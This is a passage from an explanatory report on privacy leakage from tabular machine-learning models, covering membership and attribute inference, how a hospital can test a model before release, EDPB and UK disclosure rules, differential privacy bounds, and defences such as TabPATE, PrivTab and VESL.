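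Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that moderate precision doesn't remove the risk, because a flag can give an attacker a reason to investigate someone further. They claim that moderate precision weakens the evidence about any one person. Weaker evidence would matter in court, but much less to an insurer or employer who never has to justify a decision.

The reliability condition also conflicts with another standard in *A Critical Review*, that an attack should significantly change what the attacker believes. Ruth's likelihood ratio raises a 10% suspicion to 51%, which is a large change even though the attacker remains unsure.

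A low prior applies to people the attacker knows little about, so it doesn't protect someone the attacker already suspects is in the data. If Ruth's employer has seen her enter the HIV clinic and thinks there is an 80% chance that she is in its table, the same ratio of 9.3 raises that probability to 97%. For a stranger with a prior of 1%, it would raise the probability only to 9%.

A low prior probability of membership is a good defence against an attacker who searches a whole town for a clinic's patients, because most of the people flagged would not be patients. It gives little protection from a neighbour, former partner or employer who already has a reason to suspect a particular person.

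### The average record, the worst record and the attacker's gain

The evidence suggests that the risk is overstated for the average record. Published attacks often targeted overfitted models, and LiRA became much weaker when researchers trained models more carefully. Ordinary classifiers trained on large tables with few labels also leak little on average. Small medical tables and deep forests are important exceptions, and boosted trees can expose typical records when there are many labels, as in Purchase-100.

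The evidence suggests that the risk is underestimated for the most exposed records. In the maternal health data, the most exposed 5% of records had an AUC of at least 0.977 with TabICL. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, an attacker who accepted a 0.1% chance of a false alarm would correctly flag such a record as a training member about 39% of the time. If the attacker initially put the chance of membership at 10%, a flag would raise it to about 98%. These figures assume a very well-informed attacker, but a low average can hide results this reliable.

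Some evidence about worst cases is much weaker. *A Critical Review* lists an attack on a hepatitis table as perfectly precise because it flagged one person as a member and was right. Half the candidates were members, so a random guess would be right half the time.

How much an attacker gains from a model depends on what they already knew. For attribute inference through black-box access, the evidence mostly suggests that the risk is overstated, because most of the attacks' success comes from imputation, which doesn't require access to the model. White-box access can add much more when the attacker has few records of their own.

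Sceptics are probably right that the risk of membership inference is overstated for general tables, where being included reveals little. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for a table from an HIV or addiction clinic, where membership reveals a diagnosis or treatment. Standard tests also don't measure how often an attack would wrongly flag people who were never patients.

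## How can an owner test a model before release, and what reduces the leak?

The hospital can test its readmission model before release by attacking it. Because the hospital knows whose records are in the training table, it can count the attack's mistakes. A sensible test has five steps.

1. Decide who might attack the model, what they already know about patients, and whether they will see labels, confidence scores or the model file.
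2. Run a strong membership attack with that access. Use patients who were kept out of the training data as non-members.
3. Report the TPR at a low FPR, and a separate result for each record.
4. Run attribute inference attacks, and compare them with imputation and with the same attacks on non-members.
5. Check whether any leaf of a tree holds very few people.

The hospital should make pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's abilities, because a partner may share the model file or have it stolen. Preen and Smith assumed a very well-informed attacker, partly because new attacks appear quickly.

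LiRA with 256 shadow models is a good membership attack to run. The hospital should also run the gap attack, which needs no extra training and beat LiRA on most of the tables that Pêra and colleagues tested. If the hospital has 2,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows only two false alarms, so the TPR at that point is a rough estimate. An FPR of 1% allows 20 and gives a steadier estimate.

The hospital can use the same shadow models to compute an AUC for each patient, as Knolle and colleagues did. It can then retest the most exposed patients while keeping the rest of the table fixed.

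For attribute inference, the hospital should give the imputation model the same facts that the attack uses. Otherwise, the hospital may mistake a general pattern for a leak.

Looking for small leaves takes seconds, so the hospital may want to do it first. Preen and Smith's three quick checks come from the rules UK research facilities apply to ordinary statistics. In the table, k is the size of the smallest group the owner is willing to report on.

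| Check | The model fails if |
|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | The training records don't outnumber the model's adjustable values by at least ten |
| Small groups | A leaf holds fewer than k training records or, in other types of model, fewer than k records get the same output |
| Class disclosure | The model gives any label a probability below k divided by the number of training records, for any record |

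If k is 10 and there are 10,000 patients, the threshold for class disclosure is 0.001. A tree that puts Ruth alone in a leaf fails the check for small groups. It also fails the check for class disclosure because it gives "not readmitted" a probability of 0. A forest of 100 trees with 150 splits each has 15,000 split values, so it fails the check on degrees of freedom.

The class disclosure check also rejects a tree with a leaf of 500 patients who all went back to hospital. Preen and Smith accept that this may seem too strict, but such a leaf reveals the outcome of everyone in the group.

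### What a failed attack does not prove

If LiRA finds no leak, the hospital knows only that this attack, with these shadow models, failed against this model. Another attack might still succeed. Passing the quick checks doesn't show that a model is safe either.

A small test can also miss a leak. Suppose an attack confidently identifies none of 300 randomly chosen members. An attack that can identify 1% of all members would still find none in a sample of that size about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so the hospital can't rule out that the attack would identify about 100 of its 10,000 patients. The hospital also has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the model.

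### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous information, so an organisation has a strong incentive to claim that its model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out a test for such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and asks authorities to judge each case.

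A model counts as anonymous if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract the person's data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The authority considers every method that people are reasonably likely to use, along with the method's cost and any other information they could get. It may therefore demand more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

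The owner has to document how it tested the model, who ran the tests and what they found. The EDPB lists membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction among the attacks to try, and warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. An authority can find that the owner has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance if the documents don't show convincingly that the owner's measures worked.

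The EDPB went further in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft it adopted on 7 July 2026. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to *Schrodinger's data* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, and the final version may differ. The draft sets three criteria for anonymous data, No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. The owner has to investigate further if data fails one of them, but failing doesn't automatically make the data personal.

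An inference breaks the third criterion only if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect their rights or interests, relies on the released data, and couldn't come from general knowledge or data about the wider population. An owner can check this by producing the data again without the person's record. If the inference works just as well, it came from a general pattern. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from old loans which kinds of people tend not to repay and applies this to a new applicant.

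This comparison is close to Yeom and colleagues' attribute advantage. If the hospital's model reveals a previously unknown link between HIV and readmission, a neighbour's guess about Ruth would not violate the criterion, provided the guess works equally well without her record. The neighbour's conclusion about her would still be personal data.

The draft also says that membership inference can be a breach, and a dataset doesn't count as anonymous if even one person is exposed. A low average AUC therefore isn't enough to show that the data is anonymous. But for an inference to count as a breach, the attacker must be confident enough in it to treat that person differently. In another of its examples, the board finds no breach when an attacker infers the salaries of a company's staff but gets only one right with significant confidence, and can't tell whose it is.

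This is a more practical standard than the 95% precision that Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer require, because an insurer can treat people differently on weaker evidence. The board also thinks a contract that forbids a partner to attack the model can support technical protection but can't replace it.

### How UK research facilities check models

In the UK, researchers often study confidential health data inside a trusted research environment, a secure facility whose staff must approve any results that researchers take out. Most of these facilities follow a framework called the Five Safes, which covers people, projects, settings, data and outputs. Staff know how to check a table of counts, where they can refuse any cell that covers too few people. Models are harder to check, and Preen and Smith cite interviews showing that facilities lacked the knowledge and tools to do it.

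The GRAIMATTER project produced the first UK recommendations, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). A later project, SACRO, extended and simplified GRAIMATTER's guidance and tools, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guide to output checking. SACRO's software runs membership attacks, and Preen and Smith are adding their quick checks and their rules for risky tree settings to it.

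Facilities now want to discuss privacy long before a researcher asks to export a model. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues) divides a project into design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release, and gives each party duties in every phase. The Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) makes researchers responsible for assessing, before they export a model, whether it could reveal someone's membership or sensitive attributes.

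HIC, which runs a facility in Dundee, also asks researchers for details at the start of a project, according to its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*. It checks whether they understand the risks and have the right documents, then reviews the trained model and can refuse to release it. Early discussion helps because a researcher who has already built a random forest with deep trees and few records in each leaf may have to start again.

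### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy gives a limit that holds for every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. A training algorithm A satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two tables S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set Y of models that it could produce,

Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y].

Let S be the hospital's table, and let S′ be the same table with another patient's row in place of Ruth's. Let Y be all the models that would lead an attacker to call Ruth a member. The probability on the left is then the attacker's TPR for Ruth, and the one on the right is the FPR, so TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR. Subtracting the FPR from both sides gives

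advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) × FPR ≤ e^ε − 1.

Yeom and colleagues proved this limit. It is useless once ε is above about 0.69, because the limit is then more than 1, the highest advantage any attack can have.

Applying the definition to "non-member" answers as well gives a tighter limit. With the two tables swapped, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR). Adding this to the first inequality gives 1 + advantage ≤ e^ε × (1 − advantage), and therefore

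advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

The definition also means that a flag can multiply the attacker's prior odds by at most e^ε. The last column of the table shows the effect on a prior of 10%.

| ε | Limit from Yeom and colleagues | Tighter limit on advantage | Highest probability of membership after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 10.9% |
| 1 | none | 0.462 | 23.2% |
| 10 | none | 0.9999 | 99.96% |

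An ε of 0.1 makes an attacker's flag on a record almost worthless as evidence that the record was in the training data. An ε of 1 allows some leakage but still keeps the attacker far from certain, while an ε of 10 provides almost no guarantee. A model with an ε of 10 may still resist every known attack, but the owner would have to show this by testing.

The guarantee usually covers one row, but a person may have several. If Ruth has four stays in the table, an ε of 1 per row becomes 4 for all her stays together, and the limit on advantage rises from 0.46 to 0.96. A hospital should therefore define the guarantee per patient rather than per stay.

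### Why general patterns survive

Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of 1,000 similar patients have a condition, and the true number is 600. With an ε of 1, it can add random noise that changes the count by about one on average. A neighbour who knows that Ruth is in this group can still guess that she has the condition, with about a 60% chance of being right.

Removing Ruth's record would change the share from 60% to 59.96%, and the noise hides this tiny difference. The noise is designed to leave the pattern intact, because a model that learned no patterns couldn't predict anything. This is why the white-box attack of Jayaraman and Evans still beat imputation against a model trained with an ε of 1.

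### Replacing the context with artificial patients

*TabPATE* describes a way to replace the real patients in a tabular foundation model's context with artificial ones.

1. Divide the real patients into separate groups, and give each group to its own copy of TabPFN as context.
2. Invent patients by choosing random values within each column's known range.
3. Ask every copy to predict each invented patient's label, and count the votes.
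4. Add noise to the counts. If the copies agree strongly enough, keep the winning label. Otherwise, discard the invented patient.
5. Use the labelled invented patients as the context from then on.

Ruth is in only one group, so her record can change only one vote on each invented patient, and the noise hides that change. Later predictions use only the invented patients, so the hospital can answer any number of queries without weakening the guarantee.

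The researchers tested this on five tables of 748 to 5,404 rows. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on each label. Guessing gives 50% on these tables.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPATE | 55.6% | 71.2% |
| Similar method that needs real unlabelled records | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| Adding noise to each answer | 52.6% | 61.3% |
| Neural network trained with differential privacy | 51.9% | 52.3% |
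| No protection | 76.7% | 76.7% |

TabPATE kept about four fifths of the unprotected model's improvement over guessing at an ε of 10, but the formal privacy guarantee at that setting is almost meaningless. At an ε of 1, it kept only about one fifth, which is too little to be useful.

TabPATE did stop the attack it was tested against. On the German credit table, LiRA found 10.9% of members at an FPR of 1% without protection, but did little better than guessing against TabPATE at either ε. The test used only the version of LiRA in which the attacker can't add rows, though. The much stronger attack with planted copies might find more members at an ε of 10.

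Protection reduced accuracy more when models predicted numbers. On eight tables, the average error was 0.76 to 0.81 at an ε of 10, compared with 0.41 without protection. Always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1 on this scale.

### Building the noise into the model

Alrawajfeh and colleagues designed PrivTab, a foundation model that adds the noise itself. It reads the patients' rows once and compresses them into a short numerical summary. One layer limits how much any one row can contribute to the summary and then adds random noise. PrivTab makes all its predictions from this summary, so the hospital no longer has to keep the rows available.

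The researchers trained PrivTab on millions of simulated tables with the noise already added, so it learned to allow for the noise and to be less confident when there is more of it.

PrivTab measures privacy with a parameter called μ instead of ε. An attacker can do no better than someone who sees one number and must guess whether it came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. Membership advantage is therefore at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, which is 0.04 when μ is 0.1, 0.16 when it is 0.4 and 0.24 when it is 0.6. Alrawajfeh and colleagues call privacy strong when μ is below 0.15 and weak when it is 0.6 or more.

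PrivTab was compared with logistic regression and a neural network, both trained with differential privacy, on 33 datasets at six privacy levels. It predicted best under strong and moderate privacy, and the neural network caught up when privacy was weak. PrivTab's lead over the neural network was largest on small tables, which matters for hospitals. It may still predict less well than an unprotected model.

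PrivTab took about 10 milliseconds to process a new table, while the other two methods needed minutes of training. Across all the tests, it used 30 seconds of graphics processor time, compared with about 400 hours for logistic regression and 130 for the neural network.

On the maternal health data, attacks on TabPFN and TabICL were nearly always right about the most exposed record, while attacks on PrivTab were much closer to chance.

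The main comparison did not account for one source of leakage. The researchers rescaled each column using its real average and spread before applying any of the methods, and those statistics can reveal something about individuals. In a separate test on five datasets with μ = 0.4, they added noise to these statistics too. A language model suggested limits for each column from public descriptions, without seeing any patient data. PrivTab still performed best overall.

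A mistake in the software can break a privacy guarantee even when the mathematics is correct, as Lebeda and colleagues found with private forests. Alrawajfeh and colleagues put PrivTab's privacy steps in one small piece of code and used a proof-checking program to verify the main mathematical results. This doesn't prove that the code is correct, but they found no sign of a fault in their tests.

### Rebalancing the training data

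VESL, the defence that Kabir and colleagues propose, targets only attribute inference. It first marks a person as vulnerable if their sensitive value is more common among similar people than in the whole table. For marital status, it then works as follows.

1. Divide the training data into five subsets. In each one, include equal numbers of vulnerable and other people among those who are married, and do the same for those who are single. Repeat some records if there are too few.
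2. Train a neural network on each subset and average the five networks' weights.
3. Repeat this with four more random divisions, to get five averaged models.
4. Let the five models vote on each prediction.

The defence is meant to weaken the local patterns that make a person's value easy to guess. The table shows how often the attacks were right and what the defence made worse.

| | Census19 | Adult | Texas-100X |
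|---|---|---|---|
| CSMIA, no defence | 66.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| CSMIA, with VESL | 37.0% | 62.8% | 55.6% |
| LOMIA, no defence | 69.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| LOMIA, with VESL | 35.1% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| Imputation | 65.8% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Model's own accuracy, no defence | 79.4% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Model's own accuracy, with VESL | 76.4% | 79.1% | 76.1% |

Both attacks did worse than imputation on all three tables, but the models lost three to five percentage points of accuracy. Kabir and colleagues conclude that models trained with VESL leak no more than an attacker could learn from simple statistics.

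The Census19 results show that a model can still leak information in this case. The sensitive attribute, marital status, has two values, so an attacker who is right only 35.1% of the time could reverse every answer and be right 64.9% of the time. Kabir and colleagues point out that this is just below the accuracy of imputation. But a neighbour with no records can't run imputation, and 64.9% is much better than a coin toss. The neighbour would only need to know a few people's real marital status to discover that the answers should be reversed.

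VESL has no formal guarantee, and the evidence for it comes from a few black-box attacks, so a new attack might defeat it. Kabir and colleagues didn't test membership inference, which VESL could make easier against people whose records it repeats.

### Cheaper measures

The hospital could leave HIV status out of the model. Kabir and colleagues found that models trained without the sensitive attribute performed about as well as those trained with VESL. If the model doesn't use HIV status, the neighbour can't enter both values and compare the results. An owner should therefore check whether the model needs the sensitive column before trying more elaborate defences. Leaving the column out doesn't protect patients if membership itself or another column, such as medication, reveals the diagnosis.

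Simpler trees with larger leaves are the best low-effort protection against membership inference. If every leaf must hold at least 20 patients, Ruth's row can change the confidence in her leaf by at most 1/20, or 5 percentage points, as long as the splits stay the same. With a minimum of five, the change could be as large as 20 points. Her row might also change the splits, so this isn't a guarantee. But avoiding the riskiest settings barely reduced accuracy in most of Preen and Smith's tests, so there is little reason not to do it. If the owner shares the model file, the counts in a forest's leaves can still reveal the training table.

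Showing only labels and hiding the scores helps against some attackers. In *TabPATE*, attackers who couldn't add rows did barely better than guessing under this restriction, but those who could add rows still did well. Without scores, doctors can no longer tell a patient with a 51% risk of readmission from one with a 95% risk.

Hiding the scores doesn't stop LOMIA, which was slightly more accurate than CSMIA on all three tables in the VESL tests. Hiding them does hinder the neighbour, who lacks the data that LOMIA requires, but a partner with the model file can calculate the scores anyway.
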